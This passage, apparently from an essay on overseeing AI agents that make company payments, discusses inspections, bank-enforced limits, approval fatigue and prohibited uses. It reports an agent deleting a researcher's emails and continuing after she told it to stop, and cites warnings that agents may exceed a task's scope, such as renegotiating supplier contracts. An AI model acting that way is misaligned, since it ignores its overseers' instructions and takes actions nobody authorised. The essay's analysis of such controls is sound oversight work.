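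Other patterns emerge only over weeks. If the agent always pays large suppliers first, it may regularly pay small ones late, although no single payment is wrong. The regular inspections that Baum and colleagues propose could reveal this, and the company could then add paying small suppliers promptly to the agenda. Their account of responsibility covers a single person in charge, not an institution, so the company would at least have to name a finance manager who writes the agenda and is responsible for it.

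### Bounded permissions and refused uses

The company could also restrict what the agent can do. For example, the bank could accept payments from it only to listed suppliers and up to a daily total. A limit enforced by the bank is much stronger than telling the agent to be careful, because it does not depend on the agent interpreting an instruction correctly. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

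Such limits block useful actions, such as an urgent payment to a new supplier, so people may gradually loosen them. They also do little to ensure that a permitted action belongs to the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that agents can respect permission boundaries while exceeding the scope of the task. For example, an agent with permission to email suppliers could start renegotiating their contracts when the company only wanted it to ask about a missing invoice. The study also warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. If software widened the agent's permissions whenever the clerk kept clicking "allow", the agent could permanently gain permissions because the clerk was tired.

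Finally, the company could prohibit some uses. It might never let the agent change bank details, because there are only two changes a day and a mistake could be very expensive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this choice. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can buy a very capable agent and still give it little freedom. The essay also notes that some researchers oppose developing fully autonomous agents.

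Refusal is the simplest answer to enforce within one company, where the finance manager can withhold the password. It is much harder for a model's maker, who may be unable to tell a real payment from a test or see what a customer's software does with the model's output. The maker can refuse broad categories of use, but the customer is usually better placed to decide which actions to withhold from the agent. Refusal also loses the benefit of whatever the agent would have done well, so it makes most sense for rare actions with severe consequences. Armed forces face a harder choice over data fusion, because they want an agent there mainly for its speed, which is also what makes it dangerous.
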